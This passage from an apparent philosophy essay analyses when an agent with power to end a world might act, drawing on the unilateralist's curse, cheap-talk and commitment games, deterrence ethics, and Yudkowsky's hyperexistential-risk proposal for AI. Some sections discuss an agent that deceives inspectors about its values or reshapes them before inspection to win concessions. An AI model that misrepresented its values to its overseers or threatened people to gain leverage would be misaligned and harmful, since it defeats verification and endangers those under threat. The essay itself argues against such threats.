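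This means that *q* in the formula above may be high even if people are unlikely to lose control overall. Suppose there is a 39% chance that the agent loses its power. If the loss is equally likely in good and bad worlds, *q* is 0.39 and waiting scores about 14. But if the loss happens only in bad worlds, *q* is 0.65 and waiting is no better than ending the world now.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz discuss a narrower version, in which we leave wiser successors to decide whether to settle space. They find little option value in this because most of the harm they expect would come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would decide worse than we would now. Successors good enough to hold back for moral reasons would probably have settled space in a fairly good way.

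Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, agrees that most future suffering would probably come from events that pass a point of no return unexpectedly. But he thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Even careful and well-meaning people would have some suffering left to prevent, and they might discover considerations that change how we think about the worst risks. A commenter on the post adds that the argument works best when the person who waits will also make the decision, because humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what the commenter would, even after long reflection.

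The agent in the closed world is in the most favourable position because it keeps the power itself. It could still lose its ideals or misuse the power, and the people there must live with that risk while it waits.

If the critics are right, we can't rely on later generations to prevent the worst outcomes. The post explicitly denies that we should consider increasing the risk of extinction, and recommends working on the quality of the future instead. Ending a world early because we might lose the power to end it later would also require good evidence that it will be bad and that nobody will be able to improve it.

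### When several agents could act

So far we have assumed that only one agent can end the world. If several can, and each acts on its own judgment, the world survives only if all of them decide to keep it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too much action even when everyone means well. They compare it with an auction, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize usually wins. When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the highest estimate of the benefits decides. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

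In their model, each agent's estimate equals the true value of the act plus a random error, independent of everyone else's. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose ending a world would be bad by one standard deviation of this error. A single agent will wrongly think it good about 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

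To bring the chance back to 16%, each of the five must act only if its estimate is at least about 0.8 standard deviations above zero.

Suppose agents who accept the Total View have to estimate the value of a closed world, and the standard deviation of their error is 2,200 points. Replacing 20 good lives with terrible ones would lower the world's value by the same amount.

| Agents able to act | Chance that at least one wrongly acts | Margin that brings it back to 16% | Terrible lives each must estimate |
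|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 91 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.4 | 99 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.8 | 108 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.4 | 119 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 1.9 | 130 |

Bostrom and colleagues instead calculate the margin that gives the best results on average when an act is as likely to be good as bad. If true values vary as widely as the errors do, this margin is 0.54 standard deviations for two agents and 1 for four. An agent can reach such a margin without talking to anyone, by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse affects agents who take their own estimates at face value, rather than agents in general.

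Disagreement about morality has the same effect as errors about facts. The most pessimistic theory held by anyone able to end the world sets the threshold for everyone. If three agents each hold one of the three theories of value in the closed world, and none gives any weight to the wrongness of killing, one terrible life is enough for the world to end.

### Deferring to others

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which each agent in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the excess. The agents could share their evidence, or adjust their beliefs because others disagree. If neither works, they can keep their beliefs and let the group decide what to do. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

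Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting the tallest person decide. We can compare several rules for five agents, using the same errors as before.

| Rule | Chance of ending the world when that is bad by one standard deviation | Chance when it is good by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Anyone may act, with a margin of 0.8 | 16% | 99% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
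| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Average of the estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

When all five must agree, the problem reverses, because any one of them can block a good act. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr. The ruler of the underworld agreed to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. A rule that blocks good acts more than half the time would be poor for most decisions, but many people will prefer it for ending a world, because a group that wrongly refuses can vote again.

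This table omits the people who live in the world, and a vote among five outsiders gives them no say, however reliable it is. More practically, Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, where doing so would remove the curse. Laws and customs generally forbid killing people who have done nothing wrong, so an agent who followed this advice would not end the world.

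Some writers object to conformity in general. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the model but thinks society already deals with most cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects, for example, should usually send it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and we benefit from the few who are right.

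Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for areas with weak regulation, and for new technologies. His example of all three together is future artificial intelligence, and the power to end a world would be another. The historical objection is also weak here, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure, as people could after earlier unilateral acts failed.

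### Biases that everyone shares

Averaging works in the model because the agents' errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction. It can't correct a mistake that all the agents make. If all five put the zero level too low, for example, they will all set the value threshold too high.

Several possible biases favour keeping a world. Metzinger's existence bias is one. Knutsson adds that people may find meaning or hope in belonging to a grand future, or may find it fascinating, and so risk other people's suffering partly for their own benefit. Considering only human lives also makes the trend in well-being look encouraging. Pettigrew notes that average human well-being has risen greatly over the past few centuries, while the well-being of farm animals has plummeted and their numbers have soared.

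Other biases could work in the opposite direction. Someone in despair may struggle to believe that other people are glad to be alive, just as someone in comfort may be unable to imagine torture. People can also judge a whole world by a few vivid cases of cruelty, even when most lives in it are nothing like them.

Most people may be biased towards existence, but whoever tries to end a world may not be. When many people could act, the one who does is likely to be unusually pessimistic, for good reasons or bad. That person may suspect everyone else of existence bias, and may be right about some of them. But an agent that dismisses all disagreement as bias has nobody left to defer to, and so no protection against its own errors.

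## Thresholds that another party can check

An agent that has set a threshold for ending a world can keep it private or announce it. It might announce the threshold because other people may be able to improve the world. If they want the world to continue and know when the agent would end it, they have a reason to keep it from getting that bad. A *counterparty* is another agent that may be able to improve the world, wants it to continue, and acts according to where it believes the threshold lies.

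Suppose the closed world will contain 100 terrible lives if nobody intervenes. Its government can turn a terrible future into a good one at a loss to itself of 100 units, and would count the end of the world as a loss of 10,000. For simplicity, the government has no other interest in the people with terrible futures. The agent maximises expected choiceworthiness with the same credences and common scale as before, and gives no weight to killing, so it would end the world if 65 or more lives were terrible. A government that knew this would improve only 36 futures, losing 3,600 units and leaving 64 terrible lives.

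*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a similar bargain between two states. One takes what it wants, and the other either accepts the loss or fights. If each knows everything relevant about the other, the first state takes exactly as much as the second will tolerate, and they avoid a war. In the closed world, the agent's announcement likewise saves the world and helps 36 people, but it gives the government no reason to help the other 64.

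### What the counterparty has to verify

Before paying, the government would want to know how many terrible lives there will be, what the agent's threshold really is, and whether the agent would act on it.

The government and the agent can at least look at the same evidence, though it will be imperfect because the terrible futures haven't happened yet and surveys disagree about which lives are worth living. Suppose the true number is 60, the agent's threshold is 65, and each count has an error with a standard deviation of 5. About 16% of counts will then come out at 65 or more, and an agent that acted on one of them would end a world that was still below its threshold. To bring that risk below one in 1,000, the government would have to hold the true number at about 49.

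Readiness to act is harder to check. Inspectors may be able to confirm that the agent has the power to end the world, but nobody has seen it use that power, so they can infer little from its past conduct about whether it would.

The agent's values are the hardest thing to check, because an agent that is unsure about morality may not know its own threshold. With the same credences, the threshold can be 65, 91 or 249, depending on how the agent combines its theories and whether it gives any weight to killing. Changing the scale of one theory also moves the threshold. An inspector who could read all the agent's credences would still need to know how it combines them, and the agent may never have decided. Asking for the threshold then forces it to decide, and people who decide during a negotiation tend to choose whatever helps them negotiate.

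### A line of 65 and a claim of 29

Suppose the agent announces that its threshold is 29. If the government believes this, it will improve another 36 futures and hold the number at 28. The world is then worth +3,962 on the agent's scale instead of +56. This change is an improvement under all three of the agent's theories, so none of them gives the agent a reason to be honest here.

The claim is also easy to defend, since multiplying negative utilitarianism's scores by ten puts the threshold at 29. One agent might sincerely use that scale, and another might say it does because it wants the concession. The government could not tell from their statements which agent was sincere.

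So the government has to guess. Let *p* be its probability that the line really is at 29. Stopping at 64 saves 3,600 but carries an expected loss of 10,000*p*, so the government will stop there if *p* is below 36%. Suppose *p* is 20% and the agent is sincere. The government then stops at 64, and the agent ends the world, although both would have preferred a world with 28 terrible lives.

This is one of the two main explanations Fearon gives for wars between rational states. Each state has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and each may gain by misrepresenting it. Talking doesn't solve the problem if there is no penalty for lying. If one announcement won larger concessions than the others, every agent would make it, whatever its real line, so the government would learn nothing from it.

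Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 didn't just ask Russia and Britain whether they would fight over Serbia. Russia's foreign minister did warn the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it was true. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor was hiding how strongly he supported Austria, so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor.

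The agent might have a similar reason to look harmless. If the government could take away its power, an agent with a threshold of 29 might claim a threshold of 91, or claim that it would never end a world. So the government can't rely on a reassuring answer either.

Talk can convey more when the two sides want some of the same things. A speaker can reveal everything to a listener who shares the speaker's interests, and nothing useful to one whose interests are completely opposed (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk*, 2024). For cases in between, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker in effect divides the possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, but the theorem stands.

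To apply this to the closed world, we have to suppose that the agent cares about the cost of reform. Say it wants the government to hold the number of terrible lives 10 below the agent's line, while the government wants to hold it at the line. The line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The agent can then credibly convey at most whether its line is above or below 70. If it wanted a margin of more than 25, it could convey nothing. The original agent, which wants as few terrible lives as possible, is in the same position as Fearon's states.

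Actions can be more convincing than words, but Fearon points out that a signal of resolve is informative only if someone with less resolve might not want to send it. Suppose the agent also makes choices in other worlds, each between letting 30 good lives begin and turning one terrible future into a good one. On the agent's original scale, the 30 lives are worth 210 and the improvement 108.5. Multiplying negative utilitarianism's scores by ten raises the value of the improvement to 243.5. An agent that uses the multiplied scores, and so has a threshold of 29, would therefore choose the improvement, while one that uses the original scale, with a threshold of 65, would do so only if it was pretending.

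An agent that was only pretending would lose 101.5 points with each choice and gain 3,906 from the government's extra concession, so it would have to make 39 such choices before pretending stopped being worthwhile. By then it would have given up 1,170 good lives, more than the closed world contains. A sincere agent could prove its sincerity by making these choices, but a government might reasonably not want to ask for such proof.

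### Proof instead of promises

Economists contrast cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes as a setting where people can withhold information but can't lie. If agents could prove where their lines were, one with a very low line would do so to win the largest concessions. The agent with the next lowest line would then have a reason to prove its line too, and so on, until the government could take silence as a sign of a high line.

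DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, show how this can fail. In their example, two countries are close to war over territory, and one doesn't know how strong the other's army is. The stronger country could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which its rival could then attack. So it may refuse, and the two fight a war they could have avoided.

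DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each party submits a device, such as a computer program, that reveals the party's private information and cooperates only if the other parties' devices do the same. Otherwise, it withholds the information and punishes whoever deviated. They prove that the parties can then reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it. An outcome is efficient if no party could do better without another doing worse.

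Programs that wait for each other could run forever. To prevent this, the proposed program has a small chance of cooperating without checking. That makes it exploitable, though the loss can be very small.

A party would still have to show that the code it shares controls its behaviour, and sharing the code might reveal the party's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the parties could inspect each other in a sealed environment that erases its contents if a copy tries to send out information the other side hasn't agreed to release. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for the full scheme. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that having to reveal source code may make such commitments impractical.

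Under moral uncertainty, even perfect inspection leaves two problems. If the agent hasn't decided how to scale its theories, there is no line for inspectors to find. If it expects an inspection, it could adopt the larger scale for negative utilitarianism beforehand to win concessions. Inspectors would then correctly find a line at 29. The agent would no longer be lying, but it would now end a world with 40 terrible lives, which it had previously thought worth keeping.

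### Vague lines, proxies and judges

Since the government can't easily check the agent's values, the agent might try to choose a kind of line that is difficult to exploit.

If the threshold is a vague line, such as "when suffering becomes intolerable", the government could probe it by allowing a few more terrible lives at a time. *Credible Commitments*, a lecture on deterrence, calls this *salami tactics*, which means taking steps too small to trigger the threatened response. One more terrible life will hardly ever seem enough to justify killing everyone, but 36 such steps take the number from 28 to 64.

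Vagueness can also make a government cautious, depending on how much there is. Suppose the government thinks the line is equally likely to be at any number of terrible lives from 29 to 91. Each terrible life past 28 then raises the chance that the world ends by about 1.6 percentage points, an expected loss of 159. Preventing that life costs 100, so the government will hold the number of terrible lives at 28. But if the line could be anywhere from 1 to 150, each additional life carries an expected loss of only 67, so the government would spend nothing, leave all 100 terrible lives as they are, and accept a two-thirds chance that the world ends.

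A sharp threshold on something measurable is easier to understand but also easier to exploit. Suppose the agent promises to keep the world as long as fewer than 65 people rate their lives below 2 out of 10. The government could leave 64 people below that line, as before. It could also raise the ratings without improving anyone's life, by pressing people to give better answers or leaving out those too ill to answer. If manipulating the ratings cost less than 100 units per person, a government with no other interest in these people would do so.

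A measure can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, give the example of fisheries. Managers can't observe fish stocks directly, so they look at how much boats catch for a given effort. But catches may stay high until just before a collapse, because fishing technology improves or the remaining fish gather together.

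The agent and the government could instead appoint a judge to look at the people's actual condition, as courts do when they decide whether to continue a child's treatment. A good judge would notice if the government had improved only the ratings. But the judge would be no better able than the government to discover the agent's real threshold, and so would probably have to choose one. Both sides would then need to trust the judge's moral views as well as the judge's honesty, and each would have a reason to influence the appointment. Once the judge's standard became clear, the government could again do just enough to meet it. There may also be no judge whom both sides trust, and DiGiovanni and Clifton designed their scheme for that situation.

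Any single threshold gives the government no reason to do more than avoid crossing it. If the agent had something to offer, it could instead pay the government 101 units for each future the government improved. The government would then make a net gain of one unit each time, so it would improve all 100 futures. This arrangement would involve no threat and no threshold to probe, but both sides would still need an honest count of the improved futures.

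### Experiments with certain and uncertain thresholds

Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can stop parties from cooperating when they have to share the cost of staying on the safe side of it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten. The students didn't know the experiment was about climate negotiations.

Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost a large sum. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding, and then decided what to contribute.

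When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips and that failure would cost each of them €15, eight out of ten groups succeeded. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. In the remaining 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Sixteen of these groups contributed so little that they were certain to fail. The other four reduced the chance of failure to between 80% and 93%, but also failed. On average, groups contributed a little over 150 chips when they knew the threshold and just under 80 when they didn't.

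If the threshold is 150 chips and nine people have each contributed 15, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by contributing 15 as well. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of that loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. The chip also pays its buyer €0.05, bringing the total benefit to €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1.

On these figures, cooperation should be stable only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction on 500 students, using five ranges.

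| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 made every group fail. On the safe side of the predicted dividing line, the students mostly pledged what they intended to contribute, but beyond it they mainly used pledges to persuade others to contribute more.

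Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that groups did especially badly when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. A government facing an agent whose values it doesn't understand would be in that position. Still, an uncertain threshold may be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

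In these experiments, chance set the threshold, and nobody could gain by misreporting it. The agent in the closed world chooses its own line and could in principle remove the uncertainty by announcing it. But if the world's people are divided among several governments, and those governments suspect that a claimed line of 29 is really 65, they are left with a 36-life range of uncertainty. Each may then leave the expense to the others, so an agent that exaggerates to win concessions could end up with none.

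### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

An agent whose real threshold is 65 should have little trouble persuading people that it would end a world with 70 terrible lives, because it thinks that world is worse than nothing. Persuading them is harder if it has announced a threshold lower than its real one. If it claims 29 and the world has 50 terrible lives, it would have to destroy a world it values at +1,575 to carry out the threat.

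The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same problem in nuclear strategy. In *The Art of Commitment*, he observes that no one doubts American troops would defend California, but that he has heard French people doubt the same troops would defend France. A country's announcement that it will fight doesn't make this true, and even if it is true, others may not believe it. One remedy is to remove the alternatives. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to assume it will fight.

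In principle, a country could do the same with the largest possible threat. If it arranged things so that it might have to destroy the world, and everyone understood this, it would never have to do so. But Schelling thinks it would be hard to convince anyone of this, because the other side would expect the country to reconsider and give them another chance. The arrangement also works only if the other side understands the consequences and can control itself.

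The other side must also be able to see the commitment. The abstract of *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reports that the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even slight noise in what others observe. If the government is sure that the agent has committed itself, it will dismiss an inspector's report to the contrary as an error and make the concessions anyway. But then the agent has no reason to commit itself, so the government shouldn't have been sure.

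An agent that can't bind itself could still try to form a sincere intention. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asks whether a good person could do this. In what he calls a *special deterrent situation*, a defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by really intending to retaliate against innocent people. Bluffing is unlikely to work, perhaps because the attacker knows the defender too well. A real intention would very likely work, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

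Kavka draws three paradoxical conclusions. It may be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out, because the intention prevents a disaster. A rational and good person can't form this intention, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they know they would have conclusive reasons not to do. So such a person may be right to try to become a worse person, for example by undergoing a process that makes them care more about revenge than about innocent lives.

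The agent that adopts a new scale before an inspection does something similar. On its original view, it should keep a world with 40 terrible lives, but it turns itself into an agent that would end that world, hoping it will never have to.

But Kavka's argument doesn't justify this. The "attack" here is the government's decision to stop at 64 terrible lives instead of 28, which loses 3,906 points on the agent's original scale. If each killing has a weight of 20, ending the world at that point would lose 20,056. The threatened harm is then about five times the harm it would prevent, so this is not a special deterrent situation. *Devils Bargains*, which discusses Kavka's paradoxes, adds that a deterrent intention can be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to succeed.

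### The people under the threat

Many people think that nobody may threaten to end a world, even if the threat would work. One argument for this is that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks this is a poor argument against it. He most sharply criticises the version which claims that such intentions corrupt the people who hold them. That version treats the leaders who make the threat as its victims, but the primary victims are the people who would suffer if deterrence failed.

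The closed world supports his point. If the threat fails, 1,000 people die, including those the agent was trying to help. Most of them have no influence over the government. Even if the threat succeeds, they have to live knowing that someone may kill them over a decision they didn't make. That would lower the well-being of people with good futures, and the sums above don't include this loss.

A bluff would avoid the intention to kill, and McMahan thinks it would be absurd to object to nuclear deterrence merely because it involved deceit. But people under the threat can't know that it is a bluff, so it would frighten them just as much as a real threat. McMahan also points out that someone who makes a threat without having decided whether to carry it out risks carrying it out. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, describes people who defend keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent while agreeing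 that any use of them would be wrong. An agent who took that position about the closed world would have to convince the government that the agent might do something the agent had already ruled out.

An agent could reply that it is only giving a warning, since it would end a world with 65 terrible lives whether or not anyone was listening, and telling the government gives people a chance to prevent this. The difference between a warning and a threat matters, because a warning doesn't involve harming people in order to influence someone else. The ban on threats between delegates in a moral parliament rested on the same distinction. But warning people of a wrongful killing doesn't make it permissible. If ending the world would be wrong at 65, the agent should give up the intention instead of announcing it. If it thinks nobody may ever end a world, it has no action threshold to announce.

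If each killing has a weight of 20, the threshold is 249 terrible lives, far above the 100 in this world. Any threat to end the world would then be a bluff or a threat to do wrong. The agent could still tell the government how bad it thinks the world is, which might persuade people who care about the 100 and would put nobody's life at risk.

### Labelling "dead or worse" alike

Other people can also use the agent's values against it. A *hyperexistential risk* is the risk of a fate worse than death, such as being kept alive in torment by an AI. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* sets out researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's principle that designers should keep AI systems well away from any design that could lead to such a fate.

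He imagines a machine that contains a complete and accurate account of human values. If an error reversed the sign of its scores, the machine would pursue whatever people most want to avoid. Even without an error, an extortionist could see that the most effective threat would be to bring about the worst outcome on the machine's scale. The designers would have made that outcome more likely by recording it as something to prevent.

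Suppose the agent is keeping a closed world that has 28 terrible lives and scores +3,962. An extortionist could threaten to end this world, in which case the agent would lose 3,962 points. But the extortionist could also threaten to make all 1,000 lives terrible, which would lower the score to −101,500, a loss of 105,462 points.

Yudkowsky considers giving the machine a decoy, a harmless event that it would hate more than anything else, such as someone writing a particular string of characters on paper. Extortionists would then threaten to write the string. But the machine would realise that nobody would make this threat if it didn't hate the string, so it would have a reason to remove the hatred from its successors. A decoy might last longer if it sometimes happened anyway, but the machine would then have to care about it only a little, or it would neglect everything else.

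He thinks a deeper solution, at least for early systems with limited tasks, is never to give the machine a full representation of what people dislike more than death. People who label examples for the machine could put death and everything worse under a single label. The machine would avoid all of these outcomes and describe them to its human operators, but it would have no information about which were worse.

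If the agent in the closed world used this label, it would give a score of 0 to an empty world and to every world with 65 or more terrible lives. No extortionist could then threaten it with a loss of more than 3,962 points. It would also never see an advantage in ending a world, so nobody would need to know its threshold for doing so.

An unsigned commenter on the page objects that such a system can't choose the lesser evil. If it had to choose between extinction and a fate worse than death, it would rank them equally. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. In the closed world, it would rank 100 terrible lives the same as 1,000, and would give up nothing to spare the other 900 people. The commenter adds that how serious the problem is depends on how likely such choices are.

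Yudkowsky's proposal partly addresses this, since the human operators could make these choices themselves if the system described them in time. That is reasonable for a supervised machine, but it is much less help to an agent acting alone, which would have thrown away the information it needed.

According to a second comment, a machine probably could not learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue. To learn that someone values being free of pain, it would have to compare that state with being in pain. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this difficulty and accepts that a machine trained with the single label might still identify people's full values.

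The label also conflicts with verification. To prove to a government that its threshold is 65, an agent has to reveal how bad it thinks different worlds are, which is what an extortionist wants to know. It would need something like DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme to show its values only to parties that had bound themselves not to exploit them.
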